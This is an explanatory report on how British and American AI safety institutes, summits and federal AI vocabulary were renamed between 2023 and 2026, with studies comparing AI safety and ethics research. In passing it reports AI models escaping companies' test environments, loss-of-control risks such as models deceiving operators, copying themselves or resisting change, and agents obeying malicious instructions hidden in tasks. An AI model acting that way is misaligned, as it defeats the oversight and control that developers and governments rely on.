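On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. By the end of the summit, Britain and the United States had each announced an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Several other governments followed. In 2025 Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from their institutes' names, less than four months apart. Because the same organisations continued under new names, we can compare what they did before and after the change.

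### How other governments copied the idea

The British institute was a renamed taskforce on large AI models, which the government had announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper by Britain's science and technology department, lists the taskforce's three jobs: studying the safety of advanced AI, finding uses for AI in public services, and strengthening the British AI industry. Only the safety work went to the institute, and the department kept the other two jobs, so this first change of name also narrowed the team's remit.

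Other governments could easily copy the institute. It needed no new law, because companies gave it access to their models voluntarily. It was not a regulator, and DSIT wrote that the institute would not declare any system "safe" or decide whether a company could release one. The companies therefore had little to fear from it, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* quotes the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind praising it. Singapore agreed to work with the institute, and Canada and Japan welcomed it. Germany was more cautious, saying it was "interestedly taking notice" and looked forward to exploring possible cooperation.

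Some of the later institutes were also existing organisations, or parts of them. Japan put its institute inside a government agency for information technology in February 2024. Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre that had opened in 2022, its institute that May. South Korea put its institute inside a state electronics laboratory. In January 2025 France linked four public bodies as a national institute for the "evaluation and security" of AI, without creating a new legal entity. The EU never adopted the name, but its AI Office, a regulator, took part in the institutes' meetings.

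Governments probably adopted the title partly to get into international meetings on AI safety. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed that their institutes would cooperate on the science of AI safety. A government with a similar team under another name could still join, but the name "AI safety institute" made it obvious to other governments whom to contact.

### Safety, Action, Impact

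The summits' names changed faster than the institutes' names. At Bletchley, participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing", according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. They also discussed disinformation and inequality. The second meeting was officially called simply the AI Seoul Summit, and the hosts added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. In February 2025 France held the AI Action Summit in Paris, where safety came under "trust in AI", one of five themes. India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, with "safe and trusted AI" as one of seven themes.

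At the Paris summit, which did not have "safety" in its title, the American vice president, JD Vance, said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Axios reported that nobody from the US AI Safety Institute had been invited. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the closing declaration, but for different reasons. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, the British government thought the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" about national safety.

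The summit titles mostly reflected what each host wanted. France was looking for investment, and India wanted to discuss economic development and access to computing power. The outcomes didn't closely match the titles. At the Seoul summit, after "safety" had been dropped from the title, companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks. The Bletchley summit, which had the word in its title, produced a declaration and an agreement on testing but no such commitment.

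### Britain's promise and its new name

A week before Bletchley, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the institute. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones. DSIT turned this into four priorities for testing:

- Dual-use capabilities: whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks, make weapons or run disinformation campaigns.
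- Societal impacts: psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination.
- System safety and security: how easily people can get around a model's safeguards or steal the model.
- Loss of control: whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or resist being changed.

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defined AI safety broadly, as understanding, preventing and reducing any kind of harm from AI, including psychological, social and economic harm. It defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attack.

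On 14 February 2025, at a security conference in Munich, Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of what the institute would work on. Most of these are crimes people commit with AI, not attacks on AI systems, so they would not have counted as "AI security" under DSIT's 2023 definition. The government had widened the meaning of "security", but it also narrowed the institute's remit, saying that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office.

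It is odd that the government explicitly excluded freedom of speech, which had never been one of the institute's four priorities. The phrase may have been meant for the US government. Vance attacked European governments, including Britain's, over free speech in a speech at the same conference on the same day. This explanation rests on the timing, though, as there is no public record of how ministers chose the wording.

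### Did the work change?

In the same announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" (Kyle, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). The chair, Ian Hogarth, also said the focus had been on security from the start. But in December 2025 the institute's director wrote that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit" (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). These accounts conflict, so it helps to look at what the institute did.

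| | Before February 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 23 in February 2024, over 30 that May | Over 100 by 2026 |
| Money | £100 million to start the taskforce | £66 million a year, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| Published tests | Cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, autonomous systems | The same subjects, plus persuasion and self-replication |
| First grant fund | Up to £200,000 a project, for society's resilience to AI | Up to £200,000 a project, for misuse, critical systems, human oversight and alignment |

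The tests support Kyle's claim well. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced the institute's first technical results in May, nine months before the renaming and under a Conservative government. The results already covered three of the four founding priorities, all except societal impacts. *Our First Year*, a review by two of the institute's leaders, Ilott and Leung, also began with catastrophic harm and cyberattacks.

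The AI Safety Institute had studied bias, however. In February 2024 the Guardian reported the institute's finding that a leading image generator produced racially biased pictures. That month the institute also hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts, which is hard to reconcile with Kyle's use of the word "always".

Part of that work survived. Summerfield stayed on as a research director, and in 2025 the institute published a study in *Science*, with over 76,000 participants, of how AI persuades people. In June 2026 it released a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. The AI Security Institute's *About* page now lists "human influence" and "societal resilience" as research areas, alongside cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control and autonomy, but not discrimination or privacy. The institute seems to have kept its work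 on social harms that a hostile state or a deceptive AI system could cause, such as manipulation, and dropped its work on those that an employer or welfare office could cause.

Changes in the institute's money and staff are harder to attribute to its new name. The institute was already growing quickly before February 2025 and had planned to have 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of 2024. In 2023 the government had also promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year for the rest of the decade, if the need remained. The UK government's later research budget allocated £240 million to the institute for the four years from 2026–27, or £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million on the institute's website. The bigger increase came in October 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million. AI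 models had escaped from companies' test environments that summer, which seems a better explanation for the increase than a name the institute had already used for 20 months.

The grants are harder to interpret. The first fund under the new name offered £5 million in total and covered research on "AI security and safety", according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Its maximum grant was the same as that of the fund the institute opened in October 2024. The earlier fund's description mentioned deepfakes and misinformation as well as cyberattacks, but discrimination was not prominent in either fund. The later and much larger Alignment Project is clearly about AI safety in the narrow sense, so the new name did not prevent the institute from working on machines with the wrong goals. A strict reading of "security" would have made the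 project hard to justify, but Kyle had left room for it by telling Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals.

On this evidence, the new name mostly reflected a choice that the institute's managers had already made. The sentence about bias had more effect. Before February 2025, a researcher at the institute could cite a published priority when proposing a study of discrimination, and a critic could ask why no such study had appeared. Afterward, the managers had an official reason to reject such proposals. The government could have introduced either the new name or the sentence about bias without the other.

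The government also sought a shift towards security at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, which kept its name. This suggests that the safety institute's new name was a result of government policy more than a cause. In 2023 DSIT had named the Turing Institute as one of the bodies whose work the safety institute's tests of societal impacts would build on. In July 2025 the technology secretary proposed that the Turing Institute should concentrate on national security, defence and "sovereign capability", as a minister confirmed in a written answer (Lloyd (2025), in *Alan Turing Institute*).

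### What critics said, and how the government replied

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on the social effects of data and AI, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" about the removal of bias from the institute's remit. He said the government had promised to deal with the harms of biased AI through the institute, and that it was unclear whether anyone else would now do so. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting the problem could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

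Kyle (2025) replied indirectly, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that bias was still the department's responsibility, but that other programmes dealt with it. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of reducing discrimination by AI, and the department's work on AI assurance, or methods of checking that AI systems do what they should.

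Dividing the work like this is reasonable in principle. Whether a hiring program discriminates depends heavily on who uses it and how, and Britain already has regulators for equality and data protection. University researchers can also test a chatbot for bias without a security clearance. But DSIT argued in 2023 that only governments can test for some national security risks, because the tests require secret knowledge. If the institute has to choose, there is a good case for spending its time on the tests nobody else can do.

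The division was very unequal, though. The Fairness Innovation Challenge, which opened in October 2023, offered up to £400,000 in total, less than the institute now spends in three days. Its winners also could not expect to examine a new model before release, as the institute can. An academic who finds that a model ranks women's CVs lower than men's usually finds this after thousands of firms have started using it, whereas the institute could have told the developer earlier.

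Kyle's answer also depended on DSIT. In July 2026 a new prime minister broke up the department and moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) gives online safety and misinformation to the culture department, and the Office for Equality and Opportunity to the local government department, but assigns nobody responsibility for bias in AI. Officials may have settled this elsewhere, but Birtwistle's question about who would take over is harder to answer now than in February 2025.

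The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, had a different complaint. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, welcomed signs that the renamed institute might investigate the risks of using AI in defence, but worried that it would do so superficially and help to approve systems that were not ready "under the banner of security" (Khlaaf, 2025). Attackers can exploit frontier models and extract sensitive training data, so using them in defence may make a country less secure. Khlaaf wanted any evaluation to be "insulated from industry partnerships".

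The government did not answer this directly, and it worked more closely with the companies. It announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day as the renaming, and Kyle later told Parliament that the institute's work was rooted in its partnerships with the leading companies. The institute says that its close collaborations give it "privileged access" to how companies develop their models. This access is the best reply to Khlaaf, because an institute without legal powers sees an unreleased model only if the company agrees. But depending on the companies' goodwill also supports Khlaaf's worry, since it gives the institute a reason to hesitate before publishing findings that would embarrass them. Parliament could solve this by giving the institute a right of access. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked about giving it binding powers, and the minister replied by describing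 its research on cyber, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems (Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*).

A lack of powers has limited the institute under both names. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out in the Commons that its tests had not stopped xAI's model Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, as Westminster Brief records. Abusive images were one of the subjects the government stressed when it renamed the institute, but the institute had no power to block the model's release.

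Ministers have since returned to talking about safety, though nobody has proposed changing the institute's name back. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) called the safety of the British public a "non-negotiable priority" and gave the institute a larger role in shaping technical standards. In June 2026 the institute published a joint statement with Germany on "advanced AI safety and security".

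### The American institute

President Biden's 2023 executive order led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, the federal standards agency. The institute's main achievement was signing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. NIST announced the agreements in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

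In February 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office, the institute was among the targets of mass dismissals of recently hired federal staff. Most of its employees were recent hires because the institute was new, so Axios could not tell whether the administration targeted them because it objected to their subject or because they were easy to fire. A former Commerce Department official told Axios that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might not matter much in the short term. The official thought the real danger was that the government would know less about what the most powerful models could do.

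The institute's vocabulary changed before its name did. It worked with a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations, each of which signed a cooperative research agreement. Wired reported in March 2025 that a new version of the agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members. The earlier version had encouraged work on detecting and correcting discrimination by sex, race, age or wealth. The new one gave priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", and no longer mentioned labelling AI-generated content or tracing its origin.

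Unlike the British renaming, this changed a document that members had to sign. It probably affected what they offered to do, though an agreement that lists desired contributions doesn't stop a university from studying fairness with its own money. The word "bias" stayed in the text, but its meaning changed from unfair treatment of people to political slant in a model's answers, a subject that Trump's later orders took further.

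In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's tasks changed less than his statement implied. CAISI was to remain the industry's main contact for voluntary testing and to evaluate risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It was also to look for hidden flaws in foreign models and to oppose regulation abroad that the administration considered burdensome.

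The agency's planned work depended little on whether its name included "safety". A few weeks before the renaming, the administration had been about to choose a name that kept the word, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. A source who had seen an early draft of the press release said it gave the agency largely the same responsibilities as before, so officials had decided to keep most of the work before they settled on a name. Meanwhile, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had planned a bill to rename it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

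OpenAI and Anthropic continued to give CAISI access to their models. CAISI's clearest new activity was testing Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were far more likely than agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. It also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives. A safety institute could have run the first test, but the second fits better with an agency told to look for ideological bias and promote American AI.

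### The renamed consortium

The consortium kept "Safety Institute" in its name for almost a year after the institute itself was renamed. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, announced that the consortium would concentrate on "AI measurement, innovation and adoption", and invited new members. It now has six groups. Three work on draft standards for testing, evaluation methods, and templates for documenting data and models. A fourth is developing tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts.

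The other two groups look like holdovers from the safety period. NIST is restarting a group on chemical and biological security from the old consortium, which suggests that the work had lapsed. NIST also runs a group called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. BENGAL aims to let intelligence analysts use large language models with confidence, and its stated problems are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. Discrimination is not among them, though someone who found the group by searching NIST's website for "bias" might conclude that work on discrimination had continued.

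It is impossible to say how much this changed in practice. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST never published records of the old consortium's meetings, goals or achievements. Any comparison of the consortium's work before and after May 2026 therefore has to rely on what NIST announced each time.

### The international network

The institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its first members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. A year later, two of its most important members had dropped "safety" from their names, and in December 2025 the network did the same, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Adam Beaumont, the British institute's director, wrote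 that the change reflected "a shared commitment to rigorous, evidence‑driven approaches to understanding advanced AI".

This explains why the members chose "measurement" and "science" but not why they dropped "safety", which is compatible with both. They probably dropped it so that the United States could stay. An American official whose government had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" could still attend a meeting about measurement. Measurement also suited members with different worries, because tests for bias and tests for bioweapons both need sound methods. "Safety" was still acceptable in some countries. Australia announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025, a few weeks before the network dropped the term, and in May 2026 the AI Security Institute in London agreed to work more closely with the Australian institute.

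## US orders that replaced or removed terms, 2025 to 2026

President Trump and his officials changed the vocabulary of the whole executive branch several times between January 2025 and September 2026. In some cases they also ended a legal duty or put new terms into government contracts. The broadest instruction, to call AI "Super Intelligence", has so far had little effect beyond the change in wording.

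### The revocation of Biden's order

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump issued Executive Order 14148, which revoked President Biden's 2023 order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an annotated copy of the federal AI statute. The same order cancelled dozens of Biden's other orders on many subjects, so it is weak evidence that Trump objected to those three adjectives. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he made American "dominance" in AI the new aim and asked for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

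The revocation of Biden's order ended leading developers' duty to report their safety tests, and would have done so whatever the order was called. Other parts of the policy survived under new names. Biden's budget office had told agencies to take precautions with "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. In April 2025 Trump's budget office merged the two categories into "high-impact AI". It kept the requirements for testing before use, impact assessments, human oversight and a route of appeal. The one real cut was a separate duty to look for algorithmic discrimination and reduce it.

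Trump also kept his own 2020 order on "trustworthy" AI in government and cited it in July 2025 as the basis for a new order. He was evidently rejecting Biden's policy rather than the word "trustworthy."

### The instruction to edit the NIST framework

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, recommended that NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations", but the NIST framework is voluntary.

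The deletions could be small. In its 2023 text, NIST advises organisations to prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce that handles AI risks. Removing this would cut some advice about who should look for problems. The plan does not mention fairness, which has a separate heading, so NIST could make every deletion and still tell companies to check hiring software for discrimination. Misinformation matters more in NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI, which lists "information integrity" as one of 12 risks. NIST could delete the word "misinformation" there and keep the risk, or delete both.

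The supplement is voluntary, but it has legal effect in Texas. Under a state law in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it finds a violation through its own review and substantially complies with the latest version of the supplement. If NIST removed a risk from the supplement, a company could give that risk less attention and keep the defence. However, the plan set no deadline for the revision, and it is unclear whether NIST has finished it.

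### Ideological neutrality as a contract term

On the day the Action Plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". One of his examples was an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers. Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles:

- Truth-seeking: the model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty.
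- Ideological neutrality: the developer does not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into the answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The White House later summarised the order as "preventing the Federal government from using AI models that include ideological biases". This overstates the order, which applies to buying language models and lets developers satisfy its second principle partly through disclosure.

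Under the order, new contracts must require compliance, and if an agency cancels a contract over a breach, the supplier pays the cost of shutting the system down. Agencies must add similar terms to existing contracts where practicable. In December 2025 the budget office gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Agencies must ask suppliers for an acceptable use policy, a description of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Large developers already publish most of this, and no model has to reach a set score on a test of neutrality.

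The clause may matter more for how cautious it makes companies. Trump's order defines DEI to include "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". If an engineer corrects a model that draws nearly every doctor as a man, people who work on AI ethics would call that reducing bias, but a contracting officer could conclude from the order that the correction adds bias. A company with a large federal contract has a reason to avoid that dispute.

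Trump applied the same idea to state laws in a December 2025 order. In the Federal Register text, he complains that such laws make companies "embed ideological bias within models", citing Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as an example. He uses "bias" to mean Colorado's remedy for discrimination rather than the discrimination itself.

### "Responsible AI" in the armed forces

In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted the principles that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Equitable" meant taking deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a new AI strategy. Under the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" instead of "Utopian Idealism".

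Hegseth said the department's models should not have ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, or usage policies that restrict lawful military applications, but he did not write a new definition. He gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for a model's objectivity, as a main criterion for purchases, and 180 days to start putting "any lawful use" language into AI contracts.

The contract language is the larger change. Responsible AI had usually meant accepting some restrictions, but Hegseth used the phrase to mean that the department should buy models whose developers impose none beyond the law. A developer that forbids the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons, for example, would have to drop that condition or risk losing the sale. Hegseth could have ordered this without mentioning responsible AI, but using the phrase probably made it harder for officials to cite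 older guidance against him. He also told the department's AI office to revise that guidance to match, though he did not expressly repeal the 2020 principles.

Outside the armed forces, "responsible AI" kept its ordinary, vague meaning. In June 2026 Trump issued another order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in which he took credit for "accelerating responsible AI adoption."

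### Executive Order 14434

On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House accord, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but sets no deadline for the change. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a web page that tracks the order, quotes a clause under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting".

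The order defines Super Intelligence the way federal law already defines AI: a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. Congress took this almost word for word from the OECD's 2019 definition. It is broad enough to cover a spam filter.

Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants also keep their wording unless someone amends them. A company with a contract to supply an "AI system" has the same obligations to the government as before. Researchers lost grants because of the keyword searches at the National Science Foundation, but nobody loses a grant under this order for having written "AI" in an old proposal. Because the definition and the duties stayed the same, the order is a good test of the effect of a new name alone.

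### The definition due in November

Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to send him proposed legislation defining Super Intelligence. According to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, the proposal also had to cover possible changes to references to AI in existing laws, and any further executive action. No draft seems to have been announced publicly by 6 December, but Kratsios only had to submit it to the president, so he may have met the deadline.

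If Congress passed such a law, the definition could matter much more than the name. Lawmakers could replace one term with the other without changing the scope of any statute. If they instead limited the definition to systems with abilities close to or above a person's, a program that ranks job applicants would no longer count, and any federal duty tied to the definition would stop applying to it.

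Before any draft was due, the law firm Wiley predicted in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the proposal would follow a speech Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September. In the speech, he discussed economic growth and scientific discovery, and argued against new international institutions that could hold back innovation. Wiley lists laws that might need changes, including those that authorise AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy, so a new definition could eventually affect which projects qualify for funding.

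Congress may not cooperate. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said he could "guarantee" that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". One member cannot guarantee that, but a serious bill would have to consider the narrower definition he described.

### How agencies have complied

The White House was slow to follow its own order. Inside the Suits checked its website on 2 October and found "Lead the World in AI" in the menu. On AI.gov, "AI" appeared 45 times and "Super Intelligence" not at all. By 29 October the menu read "Lead the World in SI", and officials had retitled AI.gov as SI.gov and removed "AI" from its text. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order used the new term retroactively, referring to the Biden administration's "SI policies".

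A State Department cable extended the "super intelligence" wording to emails, speeches and official titles but kept the old words in legal language and historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*). NIST also announced on its website that it was updating its communications.

*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that by December officials were mostly complying with the order but still mixed "AI" with "Super Intelligence". The State Department's page on Pax Silica, a programme to protect the AI supply chain, calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects it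 listed have "AI" in their names. These examples show inconsistent editing more than confusion about what the order requires. The energy awards also show relabelling, since the department applied the new term to some projects that still had the old one in their names.

### Two vocabularies for the same systems

Lawyers are mainly concerned that the order applies only to the federal executive branch. Dickey warns that companies may see "SI" in federal documents while state laws, contracts, supplier questionnaires and their own policies still use "AI". Wiley also mentions international industry standards. The day after Trump signed the order, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government".

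Suppose a federal agency asks a supplier to list its "SI systems". The supplier probably already has a list of AI systems for its customers or for state regulators. It can reuse most of that list for now, though state definitions vary, and its internal policy can explain that SI means AI. If Congress adopted a different definition, the supplier would also have to work out which of its systems were AI, which were SI and which were both.

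### The reasons for the name and the objections

Trump told the United Nations in September that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "fake", according to Schwartz (2026) in *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*. The order gives a different reason, that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when the old term came into use. The White House fact sheet adds that the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking. Trump also asked his followers on social media to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

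The first reason is weak because "artificial" can also mean made by people, as in "artificial light". The argument from capabilities is better for frontier models, but the order covers every system that meets the legal definition, including simple ones.

The most serious objection is that the word already had an established meaning; Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls it "an existing term of art". Researchers and companies use "superintelligence" for a machine that surpasses people in nearly every field. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently used it this way when he warned that people could hardly keep control of such a machine. The government's use of the word includes software that agencies have used for years.

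This makes some political arguments harder to follow. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported on 23 September that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to outlaw superintelligence. A reader who knows only the official term could think they wanted to outlaw all AI. Federal documents also no longer use the usual word for what people who worry about AI safety in the narrow sense fear most.

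Some observers suspect a political motive for the new name. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico describing the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The timing is consistent with that motive, but it is the only evidence for it. The name was probably not a response to the Sanders bill in particular, because Croxton's article about the president's new term appeared hours before ABC's report on the bill.

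"Super" was an odd word to choose if Trump wanted a more reassuring name. He has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", and in October he promised to ban the term from "all relevant documents". But on 4 December, while praising the new name, he added that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

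## Which harms each research vocabulary covers and leaves out

Researchers who publish under "AI ethics" write mostly about unfair treatment and privacy. Those who publish under "AI safety" write mostly about how models work internally, how users can trick them and how to train them to behave well. In 2025 and 2026, three teams measured this difference by reviewing thousands of papers. All three found that it was large, but its size depends heavily on how each team defined the two fields.

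### What the papers are about

Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. About three-quarters came from general machine learning conferences, a fifth from language technology conferences, and 2.5% from three conferences on ethics and society. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. A second version of the model removed ethics and safety papers in which the concern was only minor, then recorded the methods and harms mentioned in the remaining 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

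Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of accepted papers on safety rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, but their share stayed at roughly 5% to 7% because the conferences grew too.

Three subjects make up 72% of the safety papers: interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about keeping control of AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. These are the topics that governments and companies usually mean by AI safety in the narrow sense. Many interpretability researchers would say their work helps with these risks indirectly.

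Safety and ethics papers also rely on different evidence. About 94% of safety papers use automated scores, compared with 69% of ethics papers. Around 1% of safety papers include a study of people, compared with about 10% of ethics papers. Audits of AI systems appear in 0.4% of safety papers and 5% of ethics papers.

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people working on AI safety, ethics and related subjects, and interviewed 17, to learn why AI research rarely involves human subjects. Most agreed that research with human subjects is valuable, but those with technical backgrounds tended to value it less. Researchers also lacked time, money and access to participants. One interviewee complained that people "have this obsession with a single metric". Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so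 their respondents are probably more open to other methods than the average safety researcher.

Safety and ethics papers differ most in the harms they mention. Harm to people or social groups appears in 11% of safety abstracts and 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro conclude that whether a harm is called "catastrophe" or "bias" depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is.

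### How much the definitions decide

The 11% figure is weaker evidence that safety researchers neglect harm to people than it appears, because the coding rules did not count catastrophic risk as harm to people. An abstract that warned only that a model could help someone start a deadly pandemic would count as mentioning no social harm. The figure therefore measures how often safety researchers mention the kinds of harm that ethics researchers specialise in. Silva and Oduro did not count how many ethics abstracts mention catastrophic risk.

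The researchers classified papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless the papers treated bias mainly as a safety problem of frontier models. They warn that their finding that research on race belongs to ethics is therefore "partly true by construction". They deliberately chose the narrow definition of safety because company frameworks use it to decide which risks require action, and they offer three checks that are meant not to depend on that definition.

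One of these measures, the number of safety papers that mention race, has the same problem, because the rule determined which papers counted as safety papers. The other two are better. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, 55% appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of all the papers. Only three of the 254 described the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, though this partly results from how the vocabularies are defined, since "bias" and "fairness" are typical ethics words and it is hard to write about racial discrimination without them.

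Safety measures can themselves cause harm. Several teams found that toxic-language filters or alignment training worked badly for speakers of African American English. The teams all framed this as an ethics problem, but safety researchers would also have reason to care about it under almost any definition of safety, because their own tools were causing the harm.

Ethics researchers, too, rarely named Black communities, doing so in 77 papers (1.8% of the ethics total). The true number is somewhat higher because the model missed abstracts with indirect descriptions, such as "dark-skinned patients", and was not given the full texts.

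The definition of safety also affects the claim that safety has overtaken ethics. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had classified many of the same papers using a broader definition of safety that includes making ordinary systems reliable. Silva and Oduro gave the same label to 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, but to only 27% of those called safety. They put most of the remaining safety papers in the reliability or general machine learning class. Anyone who quotes a growth rate for "AI safety research" therefore needs to say whose definition it uses.

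### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 for keywords and used a language model to discard irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. They labelled authors "pure safety" or "pure ethics" if all the matching keywords in their papers came from one field, and "mixed" otherwise. They reported that 83.1% of collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers stay within one field, a measure called homophily.

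Homophily is the share of co-author links that join people in the same field. In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Cara study AI safety, and each pair has written a paper together, which makes three links. Dev, Elif and Finn study AI ethics, and Elif has written with both Dev and Finn, which makes two more. Cara and Dev have also written a paper together. Five of the six links are within a field, so homophily is 5/6, or 83%. If the six had chosen co-authors at random, it would be about 40%, because only 6 of the 15 possible pairs are in the same field.

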